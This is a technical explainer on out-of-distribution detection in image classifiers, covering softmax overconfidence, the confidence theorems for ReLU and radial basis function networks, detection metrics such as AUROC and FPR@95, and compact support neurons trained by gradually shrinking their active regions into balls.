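# Out-of-distribution detection with networks whose activations vanish far from the training data

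## Novel inputs, local neurons and how detectors are scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is recognising when an input to a trained model comes from a different source than its training data. Most neural networks are poorly built for this because their internal units can respond strongly to inputs unlike anything in training. One line of work changes the units so that each responds only near a learned point and outputs zero or close to it everywhere else. The idea comes from radial basis function networks, which were popular in the 1990s, and researchers revived it for deep networks around 2020.

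### A shoe shown to a digit classifier

MNIST is a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. A classifier trained on it has ten possible answers, 0 to 9. *Fashion-MNIST* (2017) introduced a collection in the same format, made from product photographs of clothes, bags and shoes. The digit classifier can therefore take a photograph of an ankle boot as input, and it will return a digit.

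Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained a network that misclassified only 0.51% of the MNIST test digits. Its average confidence in the digit it predicted was 99.1% on MNIST digits, 65.4% on Fashion-MNIST images and 82.1% on images of handwritten letters. With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10%.

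An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. For classifiers, the relevant difference is usually the class. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) treat a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution for a classifier trained to recognize dogs, because one of its classes is still correct, and a car as OOD for a classifier of animals. Their formal definition requires a region of the input space that contains any chosen fraction, below 1, of the novel source's probability but only a vanishingly small share of the training source's. Read strictly, this excludes any two sources that overlap substantially.

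Near OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes, as a handwritten letter resembles a digit. Far OOD inputs, such as the boot, clearly do not. Benchmarks define the terms differently. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls a dataset near if only the classes are new and far if the visual style changes as well. It classes Fashion-MNIST as near OOD for MNIST because their background styles are similar. Far inputs are not always easy to reject. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained classifiers on photographs of apple leaves and found that for most methods, cars were about as hard to reject as flowers.

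### From pixels to confidence

A classifier works in stages. The digit image enters as 784 brightness values. The feature extractor, which is every layer but the last, converts them into a vector of features, f. The last layer computes one raw score per class, the logit:

zₖ = wₖ · f + bₖ

Here wₖ is a learned weight vector for class k and bₖ a learned constant. Softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum:

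pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … )

The largest of these probabilities is the softmax confidence, and its class is the answer.

Suppose a classifier with three classes assigns the boot logits of −3, −5 and −6. Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Logits of 7, 5 and 4 give the same probabilities, because adding 10 to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of softmax by the same factor. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a class can get a high probability even when the input matches it poorly, as long as the input matches the other classes even worse.

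The probabilities also sum to 1 whatever the input, so no output means "none of these". The closest is an even split, but that is also the correct output for a smudged digit that could be any of the three. Training reinforces the problem, because the usual loss is −log pₖ for the correct class k, and every training example has a correct class. Khanna, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that this biases the network towards putting every input into some class.

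The alternative is a separate yes/no output for each class. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), converts each logit into a probability independently of the others. Applied to −3, −5 and −6, it gives 0.047, 0.007 and 0.002, so the answer is now no for all three classes. *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers* (Padhy, Nado and colleagues, 2020) trains such outputs with a loss that adds up one term per class, with −log pₖ for the correct class and −log(1 − pⱼ) for every other class j. Each digit 7 in the training set is therefore also an example of "not a 3". The loss has to change because softmax training does not fix the overall level of the logits, so the probabilities from applying sigmoids to an already trained softmax classifier would mean little.

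Separate outputs make "none of these" possible but don't guarantee it for novel inputs. Each logit is still a weighted sum of features, so a strange enough feature vector can make it arbitrarily large.

### Half-space neurons and local neurons

The hidden layers have the same weakness. A standard ReLU neuron computes max(0, w · x + b). In two dimensions, w · x + b = 0 is a straight line. The neuron outputs zero on one side of it, and on the other its output grows without limit in proportion to the distance from the line. In more dimensions, the line becomes a flat boundary and the active side becomes a half-space, most of which contains no training data.

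A local neuron responds only inside a bounded region. The classic example is the radial basis function (RBF) neuron, whose output depends only on the distance from the input x to a learned centre c. Its output is usually exp(−β‖x − c‖²), where β sets how quickly the response fades. This approaches zero with distance but never reaches it. In *The Compact Support Neural Network*, Barbu and Mou (2021) use a variant that, in its simplest form, outputs max(0, R − ‖x − c‖²). This is exactly zero at every point further than √R from the centre, a property called compact support.

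The table compares the three neurons at six points. The standard neuron has w = (1, 1) and b = −1. Both local neurons are centred at (1, 1), with β = 1 and R = 1.

| Input | Standard neuron | RBF neuron | Compact support neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| (2, 2) | 3 | 0.14 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| (10, 10) | 19 | below 10⁻⁷⁰ | 0 |
| (−10, −10) | 0 | below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0 |

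If the training data lay around (1, 1), the standard neuron would give its largest response in the table, 19, at a point far from the data. The points (0, 0) and (2, 2) are equally far from the centre, and the local neurons give the same output for both, while the standard neuron outputs 0 for one and 3 for the other. These responses add up across a network, and Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's softmax confidence approaches 100% as inputs move away from the data in almost any direction.

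Suppose a layer has many local neurons, with centres spread over the training data, and each class score is a weighted sum of their outputs with no added constant. A familiar input lies near some centre and activates the neurons there. An input far from every centre activates none of them, so every class score is zero. The central idea is to treat an input as unfamiliar when no neuron activates. This depends on the centres covering all the training data, since a familiar input in a gap between them would also activate nothing. It also depends on each neuron responding only to a small region, since a very wide neuron responds to almost anything.

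When a network's activations vanish, its output depends on the last step. Softmax turns a row of zero logits into equal probabilities for all classes, and a sigmoid turns each zero into 0.5. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) uses neither. Its network ends in one RBF output per class, so an input far from every class centre gets a value near zero for all classes.

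Locality is a drawback during training. Barbu and Mou point out that a half-space response helps a network learn because it keeps neurons sensitive to distant examples. A neuron that outputs exactly zero for an example receives no correction from it.

### Scoring a detector

The classifier still has to assign a class to every familiar input, so a detector is usually added to it. The detector computes a score for each input, accepts those at or above a threshold, and flags the rest as novel. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the softmax confidence as the score. Barbu and Mou use the largest raw output of their network, which is at or near zero when the local neurons are inactive.

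The literature mostly uses two metrics, and ten invented scores are enough to compute both. In this example, five familiar inputs score 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.55, and five novel inputs score 0.93, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20.

AUROC is the chance that a random familiar input scores higher than a random novel one. Five familiar and five novel inputs make 25 pairs. The familiar inputs at 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95 each score higher than all five novel ones, the one at 0.80 scores higher than four, and the one at 0.55 scores higher than two. The familiar input therefore scores higher in 15 + 4 + 2 = 21 of the 25 pairs, an AUROC of 84%. Guessing would give 50%. AUROC stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of familiar inputs accepted against the share of novel inputs accepted as the threshold is lowered. The area under this curve equals the chance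 defined above.

FPR@95 is the share of novel inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Accepting four of the five familiar inputs would give only 80%, so the threshold has to drop to 0.55, the lowest familiar score, to accept all five. Three of the five novel inputs (0.93, 0.70 and 0.60) are then accepted too, so FPR@95 is 60%. FPR@95 is very sensitive to the lowest familiar scores. If the 0.55 were 0.75, FPR@95 would fall from 60% to 20%, while AUROC would rise only from 84% to 92%.

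Papers disagree about which group counts as "positive". Yang and colleagues count familiar inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues count novel inputs as positive, so FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of novel ones. For the ten scores, that share is 40%, because a threshold high enough to catch the novel input at 0.93 also flags the familiar inputs at 0.80 and 0.55. AUROC is the same under both conventions, but FPR@95 figures from two papers are comparable only if both use the same one.

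Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so confidence can be a useful score even when it is far too high. In the opening case, Hein and colleagues' digit classifier was 65.4% confident on average about clothes and shoes, but it nearly always gave digits higher scores, with an AUROC of 97.2% and an FPR@95 of 12.1%. It did worse on handwritten letters, with an AUROC of 88.3% and an FPR@95 of 37.4%. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier labelled random noise with 91% average confidence, yet its confidence score still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%.

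AUROC can also measure the benefit of separate yes/no outputs. Padhy and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and tested them against photographs of house numbers. Replacing softmax with sigmoids raised AUROC from 70.3% to 89.3%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it rose only from 64.2% to 67.0%. Shah's leaf classifier went from 41.5% to 79.4% against flowers, but the size of that gain is uncertain because the paper's text gives the softmax figure as 58%. Even after the change, 74.5% of the flowers passed at the 95% threshold.

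Padhy and colleagues also tried sigmoid outputs based on the distance to a learned centre for each class, which is similar to a local neuron. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, this version reached an AUROC of only 61.9%, below plain softmax. They attribute this to familiar images that the network misclassified, which also got low confidence and so became hard to tell from novel ones. A classifier should have low confidence when it is probably wrong, but this lowers AUROC when confidence is used to detect novel inputs.

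Neither measure reflects how rare novel inputs are in practice. If one input in a thousand is novel and the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, the detector raises about fifty false alarms for every novel input.

### The two-moons dataset

Many experiments on local neurons begin with a toy problem in the plane, such as the two-moons dataset. Its two classes form interlocking half-circles, with a tip of each reaching into the hollow of the other, so no straight line separates them. The scikit-learn library generates the points by placing one class along (cos t, sin t) and the other along (1 − cos t, 0.5 − sin t), for t from 0 to π, and adding random noise. Because the data has only two coordinates, a researcher can colour the plane by the network's confidence and see where it is high.

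Barbu and Mou scaled the moons to fit a unit square and trained a network of 128 compact support neurons on 200 points. For novel inputs, they laid a 100 by 100 grid over a larger square, from −0.5 to 1.5 on each axis, and removed every point within 0.1 of the data, which left 8,763 points. The network's confidence was close to 1 in a band along each moon and 0.5, the minimum for two classes, almost everywhere else.

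Local neurons can easily cover the training data in the plane, where 128 small discs are enough for two thin arcs. Barbu and Mou note that in the feature spaces of real image classifiers, which have hundreds of dimensions, all distances between examples become relatively large, so each neuron needs a wider radius to reach the training data.

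## Confidence far from the data in ReLU and radial basis networks

Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks become more confident far from the training data, while the predictions of RBF networks approach an even split between the classes. Both theorems hold only for inputs that are far enough away, so their value depends on how far that is and whether real inputs are ever that distant.

### Why a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1

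At any given input, each ReLU neuron is either on, passing on its weighted sum, or off. As long as no neuron switches, the whole network is a chain of weighted sums, which is itself one weighted sum plus a constant:

zₖ = vₖ · x + aₖ

The vector vₖ and the constant aₖ change only where a neuron switches on or off. The network therefore divides the input space into polytopes, which are regions with flat faces, and uses one such formula in each. N hidden neurons have at most 2ᴺ on/off patterns, so the number of regions is finite. A network with convolutions, skip connections, and max or average pooling still has finitely many such regions.

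A minimal example has one input, x, and two classes with logits x and −x. Confidence in the first class is 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)), which is 0.88 at x = 1 and 0.99995 at x = 5. If all the training data lay between −1 and 1, the network's confidence would be higher at x = 5 than at any training example.

For the general case, take an input x and multiply it by a growing number t, so that tx moves along a ray from the origin. The ray can't leave a region and come back, because each region is convex: the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on the logits are

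zₖ = t(vₖ · x) + aₖ

The class with the largest slope vₖ · x eventually has the largest logit, and its margin over every other class grows in proportion to t. Its softmax confidence is 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−margin) over the other classes), so it tends to 1.

Confidence need not rise steadily along the ray. Suppose the logits of three classes have slopes of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 and constants of 0, 4 and 1. At t = 10, the second class leads with a confidence of 88%. At t = 20, it ties with the first at 50%. The first class then leads, with 98% at t = 40 and more than 99.9999% at t = 100. The theorem describes only the limit as t grows, so it does not restrict the confidence at moderate distances.

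The proof requires that no two classes have the same vector vₖ within a region. (Hein and colleagues write the vectors as rows of a matrix and require that no two rows be identical.) If two classes had the same vector, their scores would grow at the same rate, and the classes could keep sharing the probability however far the input moved. Scores with different vectors can still grow at the same rate, but only in a vanishingly small share of directions, so the result holds for "almost" every input.

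Hein and colleagues call the condition very weak and can hardly imagine a normally trained network breaking it, unless its output is constant anyway. A ReLU network can break it by design, though. The function

h(x) = max(0, 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x))

uses only ReLU neurons, in two layers. It forms a tent that peaks at x = 0 and is exactly zero beyond −1 and 1. With logits h and −h, confidence is 0.88 at the peak and exactly 0.5 everywhere outside the tent, however far out. Both vectors are zero there, so they are identical and the theorem doesn't apply. Nothing in ordinary training pushes the outer regions towards this flat shape, and Hein and colleagues describe it as completely open how training could enforce it. Compact support neurons have it built in.

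The theorem also doesn't cover some modern architectures that use layer normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales the activations of each input to a standard size, so the logits after it stay bounded however large the input. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, conclude that such networks can't reach arbitrarily high confidence. But this bound is weak protection, since with two classes a gap of 10 between the logits already gives a confidence of 0.99995. Batch normalisation doesn't bound the logits, because at test time it rescales by constants saved from training.

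### Temperature scaling and the edges of an image

Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides every logit by a constant T before softmax. With T = 10, the logits x and −x give a confidence of 0.73 at x = 5 instead of 0.99995, but confidence reaches 0.99995 again at x = 50. Dividing by T only moves the overconfidence T times further out, and it also lowers confidence on familiar inputs, from 0.88 to 0.55 at x = 1.

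Changing the temperature also doesn't improve detection. In this two-class example, it doesn't change the order of the confidence scores, so AUROC stays the same. With more classes the order can change somewhat, but inputs far from the data still get the highest scores, so a rule that rejects low-confidence inputs accepts them. Rashid and colleagues tested the extreme case by multiplying random noise by 10,000 and feeding it to a digit classifier. The confidence score had an AUROC of 1.1%, which means that the classifier was almost always more confident on the noise than on a real digit.

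Cameras do not produce inputs arbitrarily far from the origin, because pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1. Every 784-pixel image therefore lies inside a cube whose most distant corners are √784 = 28 apart. A ray from the origin soon leaves this cube, and the theorem does not guarantee that confidence becomes high before that point.

Hein and colleagues generated 10,000 images of uniform random noise and multiplied each by the smallest factor, at least 1, that raised the network's confidence to 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for the digit classifier, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for a classifier of house numbers. Retraining the digit classifier to give low confidence on noise raised its median factor to 3 × 10¹⁵, which is still finite, as the theorem implies.

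The scaled images mostly exceeded the allowed brightness, so the researchers also clipped them back to the range from 0 to 1. For all four networks, at least 98.7% of the clipped images still got a confidence above 95%, so this kind of overconfidence also occurs inside the cube. But the clipped images are very unusual. At a factor of 1.5, a third of the values are at full brightness, and at 28.1 about 96% are, which leaves an almost white square with a few specks.

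Confidence on less extreme noise varied between networks. The digit classifier's confidence averaged only 46.3% on blurred noise images, and it separated them from digits with an AUROC of 99.8%. The CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence averaged 82.5% on similar noise, with an AUROC of 82.7%. The theorem applies equally to both networks, so it can't explain the difference. On real images, ordinary networks often become less confident as inputs differ more from the training data.

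### The guarantee for RBF networks

The second theorem covers a network with one layer of RBF neurons, whose logits are weighted sums of their outputs:

zₖ(x) = Σₗ wₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − cₗ‖²)

Here cₗ is the centre of neuron l, wₖₗ is its weight for class k, and γ sets how quickly the response fades, as β did earlier. Hein and colleagues centre one neuron on each training example, but the proof works for any centres.

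Two more quantities are needed. Let r be the distance from the input to the nearest centre. For each pair of classes j and k, add up the differences |wⱼₗ − wₖₗ| over all neurons, and let α be the largest of these totals. With K classes and any small tolerance ε, the proof takes three lines:

1. The gap between any two logits satisfies |zⱼ − zₖ| ≤ α exp(−γr²), because no neuron outputs more than exp(−γr²).
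2. If α exp(−γr²) ≤ log(1 + Kε), then exp(zⱼ − zₖ) lies between 1/(1 + Kε) and 1 + Kε for every pair.
3. Since pₖ = 1 / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − zₖ), every class probability lies between 1/K − ε and 1/K + ε.

Solving the condition in the second line for r gives the distance at which the guarantee starts:

r² ≥ (1/γ) log(α / log(1 + Kε))

For ten classes, take ε = 0.01, so every probability must lie between 9% and 11%. With α = 20 and γ = 1, the guarantee starts at a distance of about 2.3. The weights matter little because α appears inside a logarithm. Raising α a hundredfold, to 2,000, increases the distance only to 3.2. The width of the neurons matters much more. With α = 20, lowering γ a hundredfold, to 0.01, increases the distance to about 23.

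Giving a distance is an advantage over the ReLU theorem, which gives none, but the distance can be useless for images. Suppose a new handwritten digit typically lies 6 units from the nearest training digit. With γ = 1, the nearest neuron would respond at exp(−36), or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the network would treat every new digit as novel. With γ = 0.01, the response is a usable 0.70, but the guarantee starts at a distance of 23, in a cube where no two images are more than 28 apart. If the network also has 60,000 neurons, one per training digit, and the weights of two classes differ by 1 at each of them, α is 60,000 and the distance rises to 36.5, which is farther apart than any two images can be.

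The bound is pessimistic because it assumes every neuron is as close as the nearest one. A real network's confidence would usually level out sooner. But no choice of weights removes the conflict between activating for new digits and not activating for everything else.

The theorem also assumes that the logits have no bias terms. If each logit has a learned bias bₖ, the neurons' contributions still vanish far from the data, but the logits tend to the biases instead of to zero, so the probabilities become equal only if the biases are equal. With a bias of 3 for one of ten classes and 0 for the rest, confidence far from the data tends to exp(3) / (exp(3) + 9), or 69%. If the biases equal the logarithms of the class frequencies, and 90% of the training examples belong to one class, the network's confidence in that class tends to 90% far from the data. This may be a reasonable guess when nothing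 else is known, but the confidence score doesn't distinguish it from a confident prediction based on the input.

Because of the bias, the confidence score does not show that the input is novel. The hidden neurons are still inactive, however, so a detector that uses their activations directly can flag it.

### Early local classifiers

RBF networks had such a bias from the start. Broomhead and Lowe (1988) introduced them in *Radial Basis Functions, Multi-Variable Functional Interpolation and Adaptive Networks*, and included a constant offset for outputs with a large part that doesn't depend on the input. They wanted to make explicit how a network fills in between known data points. In its simplest form, their method places one basis function on each data point and finds the weights that make the network's output pass through every point exactly. These weights can be computed directly by solving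 a set of linear equations, whereas other networks of the time learned by slow trial and correction. Because an exact fit also reproduces the noise in the data, they then used fewer basis functions than data points and accepted an approximate fit.

Broomhead and Lowe didn't design radial basis networks to detect novel inputs, and they didn't require the basis functions to be local. They solved one of their test problems twice, once with Gaussians and once with multiquadrics, which grow with distance. Lowe (2015), in *Radial Basis Function Networks*, says it is incorrect to assume that the functions must be local and Gaussian, and warns that Gaussians can be a bad choice numerically. The guarantee that class probabilities split evenly far from the data comes from activations that fade with distance, so it doesn't extend to every radial basis network.

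In 1982, *A Neural Model for Category Learning* (Reilly, Cooper and Elbaum) described a classifier that could output "unknown". In this model, later known as the restricted Coulomb energy network, each neuron stores one training example as a prototype p. All inputs are scaled to length 1, and the neuron fires for an input f when λ(p · f) exceeds 1, where λ is an adjustable factor. Each neuron therefore covers a circular patch on a sphere. With λ = 2, the patch extends 60 degrees from the prototype.

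If no neuron of the correct class fires for a training example, the network stores that example as a new prototype. If a neuron of a wrong class fires, the network lowers that neuron's λ until the example is just outside its patch. An example of another class at 40 degrees would cut λ from 2 to 1.31, so that the patch ends at 40 degrees. Training never enlarges a patch. The network responds "unidentified" when no neuron fires and "confusion" when neurons of several classes fire.

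This boundary around the known classes can be too loose, because a patch shrinks only when a training example of another class falls inside it. On a side where no other class lies, the patch keeps its initial size, which the designer picked without reference to the data, so novel inputs from that side can be accepted as a known class. In a narrow gap between two classes, patches from both sides may overlap, and a novel input there causes confusion instead of an "unidentified" response.

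Kramer, Leonard and Ungar applied the idea to RBF networks in *Method and apparatus for pattern mapping system with self-reliability check*, a patent they first filed in 1991. They worked on models of industrial processes, whose users might not notice when a model was extrapolating. A clustering algorithm places the centres among the training data, and each neuron's width depends on the distance to its nearest neighbours, not on rival classes. The network has an output bias, but novelty is measured at the hidden neurons. If their largest activation is below 0.5, the network flags the input as an extrapolation.

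In Kramer and colleagues' simplest test, a network with eight RBF neurons learned a function from examples between −1 and 1. The 0.5 threshold flagged inputs below −1.27 and above 1.09. They considered this measure incomplete because a high activation shows that some training data is nearby but not how much, so they added an estimate of how densely the training examples lie around each neuron. With the threshold set to the lowest density estimate at any training example, the new measure flagged inputs below −1.1 and above 0.99, much closer to the true interval. The data in this test, like the two moons, was easy to cover.

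### Why RBF networks fell out of use

The best-known deep network with an RBF output was LeNet-5, a 1998 handwritten-digit recogniser by Yann LeCun and colleagues. Its last layer computed the squared distance between the image's feature vector and one centre per class, and the network chose the class with the nearest centre. According to Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018) in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, a later design replaced this layer with softmax, which was slightly more accurate and trained faster. RBF outputs then nearly disappeared from deep learning.

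*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* says radial basis networks are hard to train because their centres are unstable and their gradients saturate. The centres are unstable because training moves them and the features at the same time. If the loss only rewards features for being close to their centre, the easiest solution is to move all centres and features to the same point. One version of LeNet-5 avoided this by using centres fixed by hand, which were small pictures of the printed characters with pixels of +1 and −1.

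Saturation means that the loss becomes flat, so that training has nothing to follow. An RBF output of exp(−d²) has a slope of 0.74 at a distance of d = 1 from the centre but only 0.0007 at d = 3. A squared-error loss on this output would therefore correct a badly placed example far more weakly than a well placed one. LeNet-5 used the distance itself, which doesn't have this problem, but a second version of its loss could go flat in another way. For an example of class y it was

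dᵧ + log(exp(−λ) + Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ))

where dⱼ is the squared distance to the centre of class j and λ is a constant. Suppose the correct centre is at a squared distance of 1, while λ and the other nine squared distances are all 10. The second term is then about −1 and cancels the first, leaving a loss of 0.001. Classification is already correct, so nothing pulls the example closer to its centre. For novelty detection this is a drawback, because loosely packed classes need a generous distance threshold, which also lets in more novel inputs. Habib Zadeh and colleagues also blame the S-shaped activations in the layer before the centres, whose own slopes vanish for large inputs.

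Both problems can be fixed. Habib Zadeh and colleagues kept the distance to the correct centre as a separate term that nothing cancels, pushed wrong centres out to a fixed margin, and replaced the S-shaped activations. They rejected an input if its nearest centre was beyond a threshold. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* kept the exponential output but took its logarithm in the loss. Since −log exp(−d²) = d², the pull on a distant example grows with distance instead of vanishing. The paper also replaced gradient training of the centres with a slow running average of each class's features. The resulting networks matched softmax accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Khanna and colleagues later used RBF networks to combine classification and detection in a single step.

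These networks measure distance between features rather than images, so Hein and colleagues' theorem would apply only to the part of the network that takes the features as input. A ReLU feature extractor can still map a very strange image close to a class centre, where no guarantee holds. Hein and colleagues considered proving a similar result for a class of neural networks a very important open problem.

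### An extra class that wins far away

Another remedy adds a class for unfamiliar inputs to an ordinary ReLU network. The ReLU theorem still applies to a plain version that trains this class on a collection of unrelated images. The new logit is another weighted sum of the features, so far enough along each ray, the class whose logit grows fastest still has the largest logit, and it may not be the new class.

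Rashid and colleagues make the extra logit grow faster than all the others by squaring the features:

zₖ₊₁ = wₖ₊₁ · f² + bₖ₊₁

Here k is the number of original classes, f² is the feature vector with each entry squared, and every entry of wₖ₊₁ is positive. Far along a ray, the features of a ReLU network grow in proportion to t, so the original logits do too, while the extra class's logit grows in proportion to t². Under a condition similar to the one in the original theorem, the extra class's probability provably tends to 1 for almost every direction. For any feature extractor, the weaker result holds that confidence in an original class can't tend to 1.

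Neither result gives the distance from the data at which it takes effect. In the example with logits x and −x, let the extra logit be 0.1x² − 3. At x = 20 the extra logit is 37, far above the first class's 20. At x = 5 it is −0.5, and confidence in the first class is still 99.6%. The extra class takes over at about x = 12.4, and between the data and that point the network is nearly as overconfident as before. The crossover depends on the learned weights, so any protection at moderate distance has to come from training.

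The experiments include a plain extra class trained on the same 300,000 unrelated images, so the two effects can be separated. The table gives FPR@95, averaged over five runs, for networks trained from scratch. "Shifted noise" is random noise moved 10,000 units in a random direction.

| Training data | Novel inputs | Standard network | Plain extra class | Squared extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
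| MNIST | Shifted noise | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise × 10,000 | 100.0% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary noise | 76.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 58.8% | 26.5% | 27.3% |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 32.1% | 17.0% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 80.5% |

Squaring works perfectly on the far inputs, as the theorem predicts. The plain class's results vary widely between runs. Its 20.0% on scaled noise has an error bar of 20 points, which is what five runs give when one accepts every far input and the other four accept none. The random initialization apparently determines which class has the steepest slope.

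Within the normal range of pixel values, squaring the extra class's logit adds almost nothing. With or without squaring, the extra class rejects ordinary noise and nearly all house numbers, and it roughly halves the share of CIFAR-100 images that the CIFAR-10 network accepts. The gain over the standard network comes from training on unrelated images. On handwritten letters, the squared version is clearly worse than the plain one. The tests far from the data all used a distance or factor of 10,000, so they don't show where the squared logit becomes the largest.

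Squaring matters more for inputs without a natural limit, such as sensor readings, where a fault or a misplaced decimal point can make a value a thousand times too large. A simple range check on each value would also catch many of these errors.

The last row of the table is the hardest case, because the network is trained on CIFAR-100 and must reject CIFAR-10 images, which look similar. Neither extra class improved on the standard network. An already trained network that was given the squared class and trained for a few more rounds did worse still, accepting 88.9% of the CIFAR-10 images.

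## Neurons that output exactly zero outside a ball

Barbu and Mou replace the last hidden layer with compact support neurons instead of adding a class. Each neuron's weights determine the center and radius of the ball in which it is active.

### From a half-space to a ball

With its centre at a learned vector w, the simplest compact support neuron outputs max(0, R − ‖x − w‖²). Expanding the square turns the expression inside the maximum into

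R − ‖x‖² − ‖w‖² + 2w · x

The last term is a weighted sum, which is all that a standard neuron computes. Barbu and Mou multiply the other three terms by a shape parameter α between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the α in the bound for RBF networks):

f(x) = max(0, α(R − ‖x‖² − ‖w‖²) + 2w · x)

At α = 0 this is a ReLU neuron with weights 2w, and at α = 1 it is the radial neuron again. The full formula also includes a bias, which the paper usually sets to zero.

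For any α above 0, the neuron is active only inside a ball. It is active when the expression inside the maximum is positive, which after division by α means

‖x‖² − 2w · x/α < R − ‖w‖²

Adding ‖w‖²/α² to both sides completes the square:

‖x − w/α‖² < R + ‖w‖²(1/α² − 1)

The centre of the ball is therefore w/α, and its squared radius, R_α², is the right-hand side. Inside the ball the output is α(R_α² − ‖x − w/α‖²), which peaks at the centre and falls to zero at the edge.

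The table follows one neuron in the plane, with w = (0, 2) and R = 1, as α rises.

| α | Centre | Radius | Extent along the vertical axis | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | unlimited | everything above 0 | unlimited |
| 0.1 | (0, 20) | 19.9 | 0.08 to 39.9 | 39.7 |
| 0.5 | (0, 4) | 3.6 | 0.39 to 7.6 | 6.5 |
| 0.8 | (0, 2.5) | 1.8 | 0.70 to 4.3 | 2.6 |
| 1 | (0, 2) | 1 | 1 to 3 | 1 |

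When α is small, the ball is so large that its edge is almost straight near the origin. The neuron still outputs zero outside the ball, but it is hardly local. At α = 0.1, it responds most strongly at (0, 20), ten times as far from the origin as w.

A neuron outputs exactly zero for any input whose norm exceeds ‖w‖/α + R_α, so the whole layer outputs zero beyond the largest of these distances. The logits are then exactly zero too, because the output layer has no bias. Unlike the distance in the RBF guarantee, this distance does not depend on the output weights. The guarantee applies to the features that enter the layer, not to the image itself.

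The published matrix formula for the layer contains an error. Each neuron should subtract only its own squared weights, but the formula subtracts those of every neuron in the layer.

### Training by shrinking the balls

Training at α = 1 from the start is difficult. Barbu and Mou explain that the loss has many local optima, with flat regions between them because small balls leave most neurons silent. Their method starts from an ordinary network and gradually bends its half-spaces into balls:

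1. Train a standard ReLU classifier.
2. Freeze the feature extractor and compute the features of every training example.
3. Normalise the features by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by √d times its standard deviation, where d is the number of features.
4. Train the last two layers while raising α from 0 towards 1, in equal steps after each pass through the data.
5. Stop at an α where the error is still acceptable, then unfreeze the feature extractor and fine-tune the whole network.

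The normalisation gives each feature a variance of 1/d, so the squared length of a feature vector averages 1 over the training data. The lengths clustered around 1 on all three image datasets that Barbu and Mou used. The same starting value of R can therefore be used for networks with different numbers of features. Barbu and Mou started with R = 0.01, which gives a radius of 0.1 at α = 1, and let training adjust it for each neuron. Step 4 took 510 passes and less than an hour on a laptop, and fine-tuning took six more passes.

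For step 5, they recommend the largest α with an acceptable validation error, for example an error no higher than at α = 0. This rule needs no novel inputs, so nobody has to guess what they will look like. In their comparisons, however, they picked the largest α whose test error was comparable to that of the other methods. Choosing α on the test images makes the reported results somewhat optimistic.

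Mou's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *Sparse Dictionary Learning & the Compact Support Neural Network*, provides some evidence for the gradual method. Starting from ten trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, Mou fitted either compact support neurons or ordinary RBF neurons. The RBF versions misclassified 18.4% of test images on average, compared with 7.3% for the compact support versions. The RBF versions also had high training errors, which suggests that they got stuck in poor local optima. But the comparison changes the type of neuron as well as the schedule, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of raising α slowly.

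### Two moons and three irises

In the two-moons experiment, Barbu and Mou kept α at 0 for the first 100 passes, raised it evenly to 1 by pass 1,600, and trained for another 400 passes. Training and test errors were large at α = 0, which they attribute to 128 ReLU neurons being too few to fit the moons. The errors fell to nearly zero as the balls shrank. The confident region was already fairly small at α = 0.6 and shrank further as α increased.

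Mou describes a run with a more careful schedule, designed to stop the errors from "blowing up" near α = 1. In that run, α reached 0.5 by about pass 357 but did not reach 1 until pass 1,668, while R fell from 0.04 to 0.01.

Only 73 of the 128 neurons remained in that run, because Mou removed every neuron that output zero on all the training examples. Training can no longer change such a neuron or its output weight, but the neuron still responds to any input inside its ball. In an early version of their paper, Barbu and Mou show an unpruned two-moons network at α = 0.985 that has small patches of high confidence far from the data. Compact support limits the size of a neuron's active region but doesn't ensure that the region contains any data. The algorithm in the published article omits the pruning step.

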